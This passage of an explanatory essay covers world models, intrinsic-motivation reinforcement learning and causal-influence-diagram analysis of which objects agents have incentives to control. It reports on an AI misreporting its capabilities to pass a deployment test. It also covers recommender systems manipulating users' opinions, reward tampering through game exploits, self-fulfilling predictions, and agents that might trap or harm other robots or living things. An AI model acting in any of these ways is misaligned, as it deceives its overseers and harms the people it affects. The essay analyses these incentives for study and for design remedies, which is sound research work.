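When Liu and Tang trained the same diffusion network to make a single prediction under a squared error, it still captured 95% of the events in Freeway, even though squared error favours faint smudges over definite guesses. They conclude that the improvement came mainly from the network.

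These omissions affect what an agent would choose to do. Liu and Tang had three models score eight plans from one Ms. Pac-Man position. The plans' real results were not all the same, but one of the models, DIAMOND, gave all eight the same score. An agent relying on DIAMOND would have no reason to prefer any of them, as we would expect when a model leaves out the differences between plans.

A model that misses an event may still include the object involved. For example, it may draw the ball throughout but fail to make it hit the paddle. However, Liu and Tang cite other researchers who found that the ball disappeared in five world models of Pong.

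### What training ignores

Engineers can also leave an object out by changing the training objective. *Latent action models* learn to describe what happens between one video frame and the next, and background motion can end up in that description. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model trained to reproduce every pixel reproduced a background video almost exactly, along with the shaking of the camera. Another model was trained to reproduce only the pixels inside a mask around the agent. It reproduced the agent sharply, but everything outside the mask turned into a blurry texture. The researchers wanted this result because it stopped the background from taking up space in the description.

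The method in *StarWM* (2026) automatically selects which parts of the image to reproduce, partly by whether they help to infer the agent's latest action. This criterion favors things the agent moves directly, but gives only weak guidance about things that move passively, such as the ball in a ball-and-cup toy. An agent with such a model might therefore overlook an object because it has not yet learned to control it. The method's 8 × 8 grid can also be too coarse for tiny objects.

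### Room in the latent state

The 16 variables in IC2's latent state can hold at most 16 × log₂ 16 = 64 bits. The large version of TwoRoom has 15 × 15 cells and five particles. Specifying one cell takes log₂ 225 = 7.8 bits, so the positions of the agent and all five particles take at most 47 bits. Recording which particles the agent has tagged takes another five. In principle everything fits, but only if the network learns an efficient code and does not waste space on irrelevant detail. *TaskSense* (2026) addresses this problem by filtering the image before the model encodes it, arguing that preserving a whole cluttered scene becomes wasteful when the relevant objects fill only a small part of it.

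Other designers reserve space for objects by dividing the latent state into slots. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each slot follows one object and predicts its motion. When there are fewer objects than slots, a spare slot may pick up something irrelevant, such as the horizon. When there are more objects than slots, some objects have to share a slot or are left out.

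Zhang and colleagues let the user decide how many objects to include, which is three for Pong (two paddles and a ball). The user therefore partly decides what the model covers. Their method may also fail to separate identical objects, and it represents walls and open spaces poorly, so they also have to give the model the whole image.

An agent can behave badly even when its model covers objects well. The model in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) reconstructs and predicts objects well, but agents trained on its predictions sometimes learn erratically in parts of a task with a lot of contact with objects.

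### Out of view

Keeping track of an unseen object improves a model's predictions only if the object comes back into view. If the agent never looks at the object again, training does not push the model to retain information about it. IC2 also trains on stretches of 50 steps, while a TwoRoom episode lasts 100, so training does not directly teach the model to keep track of a particle that stays out of view for more than 50 steps.

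How an agent treats an unseen object depends on how its model fails. If the object disappears from the latent state, the agent has no reason to go back for it. If the model keeps the object frozen where the agent last saw it, the agent will be certain of the object's position and believe that it never changes. An agent that seeks low visitation entropy would then have no reason to stop the object, because its model already represents the object as stationary.

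The model can also exaggerate uncertainty. The belief in IC2 treats its 16 variables as independent. Suppose one variable encodes a particle's row and another its column, and the particle is in either the top left or the bottom right of a 2 × 2 block. The true uncertainty is 1 bit, but treating the variables as independent also allows the other two corners, which gives 2 bits. An agent with this belief could overestimate the benefit of looking.

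An explicit list of objects makes it easier to keep track of hidden ones. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for planning when some objects block the view of others, stores a position for every object and predicts how each action will change it. It computes visibility separately, so an object can remain in the state while hidden. But the method assumes that no objects are added or removed, so it cannot predict that a new ball will roll in from outside.

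### A small probability and a missing variable

An agent that thinks an object is unlikely can still have a reason to look for it. Suppose a robot is about to reverse out of a room and gives a probability of 1% to there being a ball behind it. Hitting the ball would cost 1,000 points. The robot could take a safe detour for 5 points, or it could look behind it for 1 point and take the detour only if it sees a ball. Its expected costs are:

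- 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for reversing without looking
- 5 points for taking the detour
- 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.05 points for looking first.

A robot that models the ball looks before reversing. A robot with no variable for the ball expects to lose nothing by reversing straight out, so it expects that looking would only lose it a point.

The same is true of an agent that wants low entropy. If it believes there is a 1% chance that a ball is in the room, in one of eight equally likely places, the ball adds 0.11 bits to the entropy of its belief, which the agent could remove by looking around. If the agent has no variable for the ball, the ball adds no entropy for it to remove.

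A robot also won't look for the ball if it has a variable for the ball but assigns zero probability to the ball being there. Bayesian updating can't correct this, because it multiplies the old probability by another number, and the result is still zero. This robot needs a nonzero probability, whereas a robot that is unaware of the ball needs a new variable.

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study agents that start without some of the variables they need. Their example is a system that prescribes a drug without knowing about a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. They assume that an agent cannot observe a variable it is unaware of, so the system would not notice the trait. It might only find that patients who look the same to it respond differently. They also assume that an agent cannot perform an action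 it is unaware of, though they admit that it might do so by accident, such as by leaning on a button.

If the agent does badly enough, an expert tells it that a different action would have been better. Together with two other kinds of advice, this guarantees that the agent eventually behaves almost optimally, whatever it was unaware of at first. The expert must be cooperative, never wrong and fully informed about the problem, and these conditions are hard to meet outside a simulation.

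### How likely discovery has to be

An agent without an expert might search for what it is missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models this search with a special "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new ordinary action. An agent that does not realise it is missing anything ignores the actions it is unaware of, while one that realises something is missing has to decide how long to keep exploring.

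They write D(1, t) for the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds, if one action remains undiscovered and the previous attempts have all failed. The probability that the agent still hasn't found the action after T attempts is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, T)).

In their example, D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The product then equals (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which is 3/4 after one attempt and about 0.505 after 100. It never falls below 1/2, so the agent has at best an even chance of finding the action, even if it explores forever. If the probability fell more slowly, as D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the product would be 1/(T + 1). The agent would then have a 99% chance of finding the action within 99 attempts and would almost certainly find it eventually.

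Whether an agent can learn to behave almost optimally depends on whether the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … is finite. Halpern and colleagues prove that if it is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, even if the agent knows how many actions there are and how large the best reward is. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX learns to behave almost optimally, but it might take an extremely long time. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) gives the condition for learning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem: the sum over the first T attempts must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of T.

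The condition is easier to satisfy in some searches than in others. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each place they rule out. If an agent learning to fly a helicopter tries random manoeuvres from a finite set, its chance of finding a useful one on each try stays constant, so the sum of those chances is infinite. A mathematician who has failed to find a proof for a long time may reasonably expect less from each further attempt. Rong and colleagues applied the framework to a humanoid robot that had to discover how to walk, and the robot found both forward and backward gaits.

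The same arithmetic applies to finding an object. If an agent in an empty room has a constant chance of wandering through the door at each step, it will almost certainly find the particles eventually. If the agent reduces its exploration too quickly, the sum of those chances may be finite, and the agent may never find them.

Halpern and colleagues are mainly concerned with unknown actions. They consider unknown states less of a problem, because an agent can discover them by trying the actions it already has. This assumes the agent can tell when it has reached a new state. If two states differ only in where the ball is, an agent with no variable for the ball will treat them as the same state, however often it visits them.

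### When awareness grows

Once an agent discovers something new, it has to fit the discovery into its existing beliefs. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø point out that ordinary Bayesian updating can rule possibilities out but cannot add new ones. They propose that when a new possibility appears, the agent should take probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had.

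Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a draught is moving a door and a 40% chance that a loose hinge is. The agent then discovers that particles exist and might be hitting the door. If it gives this new explanation 20%, the other two fall to 48% and 32%, so the draught is still one and a half times as likely as the hinge. The rule preserves that ratio but does not determine how much probability the new explanation should get.

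Karni and Vierø also describe people who were familiar with the things involved but did not know how they were connected. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever, which made the epidemic worse. The doctors did not know that mosquitoes carried the disease, so they had no reason to control mosquitoes to prevent it. An agent can therefore have an object in its model and still have no incentive to control it, if the model leaves out what the object does.

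The decision makers in that theory act at every stage as if their current view of the world were complete. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), they suspect that it is not. The new theory adds an outcome that means "none of the above" and gives it a probability and a utility. For example, if two medicines can each succeed or fail, there are 2² = 4 possible states of the world. Adding an unknown outcome, such as a side effect that nobody has thought of, raises the number to 3² = 9.

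The utility of the unknown outcome reflects how the decision maker feels about surprises. Someone who fears them will be more cautious, especially if they seem likely, while someone who finds them exciting may seek them out. Discoveries can raise or lower the probability of further surprises. Karni and Vierø suggest that exploring the Earth left less of it to discover, but that finding the structure of DNA made people realise how much more there was to learn.

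An artificial agent with a "none of the above" outcome could therefore have a reason to explore even if it had no variable for the particles. If that outcome had a low enough utility, the agent would instead have a reason to stay in the empty room. It would have no reason in either case to tag a particle to stop it, because it couldn't compare a world in which particles move with one in which they don't until it had discovered particles.

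## What the IC2 experiments found

The calculations for a single particle gave the best policy under each of the four rewards. Rhinehart and colleagues then trained agents on the same rewards. For three of them, the agents often did something other than the best policy from those calculations.

### Particles, a box and monsters

The experiments needed environments in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and can affect things that move. Standard benchmarks usually let the agent see most of its surroundings, so Rhinehart and colleagues built some of the environments themselves.

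The large version of TwoRoom has 15 × 15 cells and five particles, and the agent sees the 5 × 5 area around it. Rhinehart and colleagues also used a small version with 5 × 5 cells, two particles and a 3 × 3 view. At each of 100 steps, the agent can move, tag or do nothing. Control here means finding the particles and stopping them.

In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box, which it sees through a camera. The agent can capture the box by tagging it from nearby, which freezes it, or by standing where the box has no room to escape. An episode lasts 150 steps.

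DefendTheCenter comes from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent stands in the middle of a circular arena while monsters approach. It can turn left, turn right or shoot. Control here means killing monsters. An episode lasts 500 steps.

The agents with an intrinsic reward received no external reward, not even the game's points. Rhinehart and colleagues evaluated the agents after 5 million steps (50,000 episodes of TwoRoom). For each method, they trained three agents from different random seeds and tested each for 50 episodes, or 150 per method.

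They also tested the sum of the niche-creation and infogain rewards, and two earlier methods. One was Berseth and colleagues' SMiRL, applied to the agent's observations. The other estimates the agent's empowerment from an image and uses the estimate as a reward. For comparison, they included a policy that picks actions at random and an "oracle" with information the other agents lack. In TwoRoom and the room with the box, the oracle follows a script that sends it to the nearest moving object to freeze it. In the arena, it is a network trained on the game's own points.

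The following table shows how much control each agent had.

| Agent | Particles stopped (small TwoRoom) | Particles stopped (large TwoRoom) | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + infogain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Infogain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
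| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

This one shows how much of the time the objects were in view. For monsters, it gives the average number in view.

| Agent | Particles (small TwoRoom) | Particles (large TwoRoom) | Box | Monsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 66% | 46% | 67% | 0.94 |
| Niche creation + infogain | 94% | 50% | 88% | 1.16 |
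| Niche creation | 46% | 0% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Certainty | 1% | 0% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Infogain | 55% | 23% | 54% | 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 27% | 9% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Random | 28% | 14% | 16% | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 91% | 46% | 96% | 0.80 |

### Agents that took control

The random policy stopped 61% of the particles in the small TwoRoom, even though it had no incentive to stop any. One of its six actions is tagging, and in a room that small the particles are never far away. An agent therefore has to stop more particles than the random policy before we can conclude that its reward leads to control.

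IC2 was the only reward that did so in all four tests. In the arena, its agents killed as many monsters as the oracle and scored 2,506 points to the oracle's 2,551, although they were not trained on points. They did less well in the large TwoRoom. They stopped 58% of the particles, but the entropy of the particles' actual positions over the episode was still 3.13, compared with 3.32 for agents that left every particle alone and 1.02 for the oracle. Perhaps the particles had already moved through many cells before the IC2 agents reached them.

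Agents trained on the sum of niche creation and infogain did better than IC2 agents in the large TwoRoom and captured the box for longer, but they killed no monsters in the arena. Rhinehart and colleagues write that both rewards led to a high degree of control in every environment, which is not true of the summed reward in the arena. They note elsewhere that the agents there behaved much like the infogain agents and kept the monsters in view, and they suspect that infogain outweighed niche creation in the sum.

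The two rewards led agents to capture the box in different ways. The IC2 agents tended to approach the box and freeze it. The agents with the summed reward tended to trap it against a wall without freezing it, so that it bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that a box that still moves somewhat continues to provide infogain reward. The entropy of the box's positions was −0.96 with IC2, −0.06 with the summed reward, and 0.12 with the random policy. (Entropy can be negative for continuous positions.) Some of the difference comes from a few poor training runs with the summed reward.

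Rhinehart and colleagues also plotted the rewards step by step for a few short stretches with the box. The IC2 and niche-creation rewards fell while the agent approached the box to trap it, then rose once it had trapped the box. Trapping the box therefore increases total reward only if enough of the episode remains, as with the walk to the particle in the 100-step example. Freezing the box brought high rewards of every kind except infogain.

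### Agents that watched

The infogain agents behaved as the calculations predicted, except in the large TwoRoom, where they stopped about as many particles as the random policy did. In the small TwoRoom, they had particles in view about twice as much as the random policy did but stopped none. In the arena, they swung the camera back and forth around a nearby monster. They saw more monsters than most of the other agents did but killed almost none.

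Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found the same fixation in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a latent state from images, when it could see only part of a grid world. Their information-gain reward works like the infogain reward. It led the agent to explore thoroughly in worlds where nothing moved at random. Where walls or balls moved at random, the agent followed the movements and hardly left its starting area.

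In some of the IC2 experiments, but not all, the empowerment agents looked at objects without controlling them. They saw particles 46% of the time in the small TwoRoom and stopped none. They saw the box slightly more than the random policy did and captured it slightly less. In the large TwoRoom they neither saw nor stopped any particles, and in the arena they killed two more monsters than the random policy did.

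These results may reflect how hard empowerment is to estimate from images. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards using DreamerV3. Many rewards related to empowerment helped agents that sensed their own joint positions, but did no better than random exploration in a game that the agents saw as images. Keller and colleagues suspect that the mutual information estimates behind these rewards do not scale well to images. The environment also matters, since the empowerment agents that Mantiuk and colleagues trained settled in open areas when nothing moved at random, but kept roaming when things did.

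### Agents that hid

The SMiRL agents had less control than the random policy in all four tests. They saw objects about as often as the random policy did, except in the large TwoRoom, where they saw particles 9% of the time, compared with 14% for the random policy. Rhinehart and colleagues describe the agents as hiding from moving objects, but these figures are better evidence that the agents did not seek control than that they hid.

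Two rewards that should have discouraged hiding produced the clearest cases of it. The niche-creation reward favoured tagging in the particle example, but in the experiments it led to less control than the random policy in every environment. In the large TwoRoom, agents with this reward almost never saw a particle. Neither did agents with the certainty reward, which should have led them to look for particles.

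In the arena, the niche-creation agents shot the monsters they could see at the start and then alternated between turning left and right. They had no action for standing still, so this kept the camera on the area they had just cleared. They had fewer monsters in view than any other agent, including the oracle.

One possible explanation is that training did not find the best policy. An agent that has settled in the empty room has to give up a good score for many steps before it can do better, and three seeds are too few to show how often an agent would do this.

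Another explanation is that the models did not track objects out of view, which would make these agents real examples of the demon that does not know the particles exist. But this could not explain why the IC2 agents went out and took control instead of hiding, which would have earned them the highest possible reward whatever their model tracked. Rhinehart and colleagues attribute the difference between IC2 and niche creation in the arena to IC2's bonus for uncertainty.

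The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the agents differed in their models as well as their rewards. If a control policy hid, half of the new episodes used to train its model showed little except an empty room.

### Later work

Several researchers have since tried to stop surprise-minimising agents from hiding. None of the studies below repeats the experiments with the particles, the box or the monsters.

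In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) had two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy was rewarded for unsurprising observations, and the Explore policy was rewarded for leaving the Control policy somewhere surprising. They tested this in a grid of four rooms, where the agent had a 5 × 5 view. Some rooms were empty, and others had lights that changed colour at random. A SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. With two policies, the agent visited every room during training. The Control policy first learned to retreat to an empty room, then the Explore policy learned to go back to the lights, and then the Control policy learned to lock the door.

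Locking the door controls what the agent will see but leaves the lights flashing, as we would expect with a reward that depends only on observations.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent choose before each episode whether to minimise or maximise surprise. The agent learns to prefer whichever choice moves the entropy of the states it visits further from what a random policy would produce. Their test environments included two simple ones: Butterflies, where the agent can catch butterflies that fly about at random, and Maze, where it has to find the exit and nothing else moves.

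An agent that always minimised surprise caught butterflies, which stopped them from moving around, but stood still in the maze. An agent that always maximised surprise found the exit but avoided the butterflies. The adaptive agent learned to maximise surprise in the maze. On a large 32 × 32 map, it learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. But when butterflies were very dense, it learned to avoid them. A random policy already catches many butterflies in a crowded space, so avoiding them changed the entropy more than catching them did.

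Hugessen and colleagues' agents see the whole map in these environments, so a butterfly affects the reward wherever it is. The results therefore provide little evidence about unseen objects. SMiRL's behaviour also seems to depend on how researchers implement it. In the Atari game *Freeway*, it scored highest of the five methods that Fickinger and colleagues compared, but the version that Hugessen and colleagues tested scored zero.

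In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) use one reward for both cases. Their method, PRIME, rewards an agent for learning how the world works and penalises actions with unpredictable results. They trained 15 agents per method on the small versions of the same two environments. The last column gives the highest share of 20 consecutive episodes in which the agent reached the exit.

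| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Maze exit reached (peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement among models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL's advantage over the random policy in Butterflies is small, but its agents trained for only 250,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the study by Hugessen and colleagues. PRIME works in both environments, but so does random network distillation, an older method that rewards an agent for observations where it poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network. The share of episodes in which PRIME's agents reached the maze exit fell to 4% by the end of training, because the reward for learning fades once there is nothing left to learn.

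PRIME also shows how including an object in an agent's counts can create an incentive to affect it. The method estimates how much the agent still has to learn by counting how often the agent has been in each situation, and Furutanpey and Dustdar include the number of remaining butterflies in their definition of a situation. Catching a butterfly therefore takes the agent into a less familiar situation, which they identify as the main source of novelty. If the count had covered only the agent's position and action, it would have given no reward for a catch.

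Keller and colleagues' comparison is the broadest of these, but none of its three families of rewards includes rewards for low entropy. They held each reward fixed while changing how the model learned, either by redrawing images or by predicting features of them. The best combination of reward and model depended on the task. They measured how useful the models were for later tasks, not which objects the models represented.

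### The missing experiment

The remark about the demon predicts what will happen if an object is missing from an agent's model while the reward stays the same. Rhinehart and colleagues report no such experiment. They compared rewards, and in each case they wanted the model to include the moving objects. Their results show that some agents with learned models seek out and control moving objects without outside rewards. Only the argument supports the claim that the agents would not have done so without those objects in their models.

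TwoRoom would be a good place to test the argument. In the small version, one particle could be blue and the other green. The experimenter would erase the green particle from every image the model receives, in training and in testing, but leave it moving around the room, where the agent could still tag it. If the argument is right, the agent will go after the blue particle and ignore the green one. Swapping the colours in half of the runs would rule out a preference for one colour. The reward should be IC2 or the sum of niche creation and infogain, because an agent rewarded only for niche creation might hide from both particles.

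The control policy in IC2 receives only the agent's belief, so erasing the green particle would also hide it from the policy. The agent would then be unable to aim at the particle, so failing to tag it would not show a lack of incentive. The policy should therefore also receive the original image, while the reward depends only on the belief. The agent would then be able to find and stop the green particle but would gain nothing by doing so.

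The agent would still sometimes tag the green particle by accident. The experimenter could find out how often by replaying the agent's recorded actions in rooms where the green particle starts somewhere else. Furutanpey and Dustdar made a similar comparison in Butterflies, calculating that policies blind to the butterflies' positions would catch 2.45 per episode. If the agent tagged the green particle clearly more often than in the replays, that would count against the argument, provided the particle was really absent from the model.

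One way to check that the model leaves out the green particle is to train a separate network to predict the particle's position from the latent state. If the network does better than chance, the model still contains some information about the particle, perhaps because the particle gets in the agent's way. Writing the model by hand is safer, and only the policy would then have to be learned. The small TwoRoom has at most 25³ × 4 = 62,500 combinations of positions and tags, not counting the particles' directions of motion, so a program could update the exact belief at every step, with or without a variable for the green particle.

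A third version of the model could include the green particle but keep it frozen where the agent last saw it. Comparing the versions would show whether the incentive to control the particle depends on representing the particle itself or its motion.

### Other robots and living things

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that their method could be dangerous outside a simulation. If several robots in the same place had niche-based rewards, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, such an agent might also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce future uncertainty more.

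The experiments make this warning plausible. The IC2 agents killed as many monsters as an agent trained with the game's points as its reward, though they received no reward for killing. People and animals are also hard to predict, so if such an agent modeled them well, it would have a reason to restrain them. Leaving people and animals out of the model would remove that reason, but the agent could still harm them by accident.

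## How an agent with a goal finds things worth controlling

Rhinehart and colleagues rewarded their agents for making the world predictable, so any moving object in an agent's model was a possible target. Most AI systems have a narrower task, such as delivering coffee or getting people to click on posts. Such an agent has a reason to control an object only if it can affect the object and the object can affect its task. Researchers have formalized this condition as a theorem about diagrams of an agent's situation. The theorem applies whether a diagram shows the true situation or the agent's model of it.

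### A recommender and its user

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that chooses which posts to show a social media user and scores a point for every click. They represent it with a causal influence diagram. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent tries to maximise, and a chance node for anything else. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of that variable when it chooses.

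The recommender decides which posts to show, knowing only an estimate of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks in two ways:

- posts → clicks
- posts → later opinions → clicks.

People click on posts they like, but the posts they see also change what they like.

Suppose the system can show mild posts, which leave the user moderate, or inflammatory posts, which make the user angry. The table gives made-up click counts, including for combinations that would not normally occur.

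| Posts shown | Moderate user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 5 |
| Inflammatory | 8 | 15 |

The best choice is to show inflammatory posts, which get 15 clicks. If the same posts had left the user moderate, they would have got only 8. The system's high score therefore depends on the change in the user's opinions.

### The definition

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define an incentive by this kind of comparison. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation c that it might face and some alternative decision d for which

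E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

The right side is the utility the agent expects from following its policy. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d instead. The left side is the utility the agent would expect if X took the value X_d while everything else responded to the decision it actually made. In the example, X is the user's later opinions, d is showing mild posts, and the two sides are 8 and 15.

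Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

Either side of the formula can be larger. If inflammatory posts also drove some users to delete their accounts, the system would get more clicks without that effect. It would then also have an incentive to control account deletions, in this case by preventing them.

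Unlike earlier definitions, this one excludes anything the agent cannot affect, such as the ball behind glass. Carey and colleagues object that the earlier definitions would give a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

### The theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility node:

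decision → … → X → … → utility.

To see why the path is necessary, suppose there isn't one. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, or no path leads from X to utility.

1. If no path leads from the decision to X, choosing d instead would not change X. So X_d = X, and replacing X with X_d makes no difference to utility.
2. If no path leads from X to utility, replacing X with any other value makes no difference to utility.

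The two sides of the formula are therefore equal in every situation and for every alternative decision, so there is no incentive.

For the converse, we only need one set of numbers that produces an incentive. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and let utility equal the last value. The agent will choose 1 and get a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have if the agent chose 0, utility would be 0, so the agent has an incentive on X.

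A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee it. If moderate and angry users clicked equally often on everything, the recommender would have no incentive to change their opinions, even though the diagram would have the same arrows. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that their graphical method can therefore overestimate incentives. They expect such exceptions to be rare, by analogy with a known result about causal graphs. Without a path, however, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

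*MONA* (2025) applies the theorem to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and so on, and each state also affects a reward. Paths from the action to a reward can therefore be long, and the agent can have a control incentive on every later state.

### Cutting the path

Designers can use the theorem to remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The user's later opinions then cannot affect the system's utility. If the user was originally moderate, the predicted clicks are 10 for mild posts and 8 for inflammatory ones, so the system shows mild posts. If the user was already angry, it would show inflammatory posts and might make the user angrier, but only as a side effect.

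Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that gets a reward for being right. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. A path leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, uses a biased coin toss to decide what happens to each answer. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is zero whatever happens, so nothing in the world can affect it. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy, but nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect the world. The system therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it through its answer.

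### Whose diagram?

An analyst draws these diagrams to describe the agent's real situation, which may differ from the agent's own picture of it, as in the story of Louis and his uncle. If its model treats opinions as fixed, the recommender will not choose inflammatory posts in order to make the user angry, even if the posts would have that effect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that incentives often depend as much on the agent's beliefs as on reality. These beliefs include the agent's assumptions about what causes what, as well as its estimate of the current state.

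An analyst can also miss a path that the agent finds. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that a player can make *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. An agent could in principle use such a trick to change its reward. A diagram of the game as designed would have no arrow from the buttons to the program that calculates the reward, so an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that the agent had no incentive to tamper with that program.

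For differences of this kind, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point to *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008), which gives each agent's mental model its own diagram. A mental model can include further diagrams of what other agents think. Gal and Pfeffer also distinguish the best strategy according to an agent's model from what the agent does, since people and programs do not always follow their models.

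*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the idea to agents that disagree about the structure of the situation. (A MAID is an influence diagram with several agents.) In its example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system, which has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities with probability 0.9. The system knows its own capability level and reports either "high" or "low". It gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

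The human is really testing for honesty and can see the system's capabilities directly. Deploying an honest system gives the human a utility of 1, deploying a dishonest one gives −5, and not deploying gives 0. The human therefore does best to deploy the system only if its report is true.

The AI system believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only the report. In its diagram, the human gets 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. If the system always reports "low", the human in this diagram expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying it, which is more than 0. So the system expects the human to deploy it whenever it reports "low".

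The table shows the AI system's expected utility, given the human's policy in each diagram.

| AI system's policy | In its own diagram | In the true diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.8 | 1 |
| Always report "low" | 1 | 0.8 |

The system will therefore hide high capabilities, and the human will refuse to deploy it whenever it does. Foxabbott and colleagues note that this combination is not an equilibrium in either diagram, so an analyst who looked at only one would not predict it.

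If we hold the human's policy fixed, both diagrams have a path from the report through the human's decision to the AI system's utility. The system has an incentive to control that decision in both, but is wrong about which report will do it. So knowing what an agent has an incentive to control may not be enough to predict what it will do. Holding the policy fixed is also a simplification. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that other agents often adapt, in which case the single-decision theorem may give the wrong answer.

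Foxabbott and colleagues add in a footnote that we can read the "true" diagram as the outside modeller's beliefs. An analyst who compares an agent's diagram with reality is then comparing it with another diagram, which may also have gaps.

### No variable for the thing itself

The theorem's proof does not require the diagram to be accurate, so the theorem also applies to the agent's own diagram. An agent that maximises expected utility in that diagram has no incentive to control X unless the diagram has a path from its decision through X to its utility. There is no such path if the diagram has no variable for X, no path from the decision to X, or no path from X to utility.

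*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates a missing variable with a story from colonial India. A governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt them. Some people bred cobras to collect the bounty, and many of the snakes escaped.

In this version, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. Without a bounty, the population is 1 and the governor's utility is −2. He expects a bounty to reduce the population to 0 and raise his utility to −1, after the cost of the bounty. Instead, the population rises to 2 because people breed snakes, and his utility falls to −5. The governor had no reason to discourage breeding because his model had no variable for it. If he had thought of breeding, he might have refused to pay for farmed snakes.

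The governor's model gave the increase a probability of zero, so he cannot use ordinary Bayesian updating to revise his beliefs. In Halpern, Piermont and Vierø's framework, he has a set of backup beliefs for such cases, and he switches to a model that includes breeding. That model has a path from the bounty through breeding to the number of snakes, so he now has an incentive to control breeding. He therefore withdraws the bounty.

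The governor learns from the surprise that his model is wrong, but he cannot learn from it alone that people are breeding snakes. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø describe the backup beliefs as the analyst's model of how the governor will behave, not as beliefs he consciously holds. They therefore assume that he finds the right explanation, without saying how.

An agent with no variable for X can still learn that an action leads to reward without learning why, and it may then affect X systematically.

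### No link from the decision

An agent may know that X matters but not realise that it can affect X. The question-answering system would be in this position if it modelled companies, bankruptcies and its own reward, but treated its answers as forecasts that don't affect events. It would try to predict bankruptcies accurately and would have no incentive to cause them.

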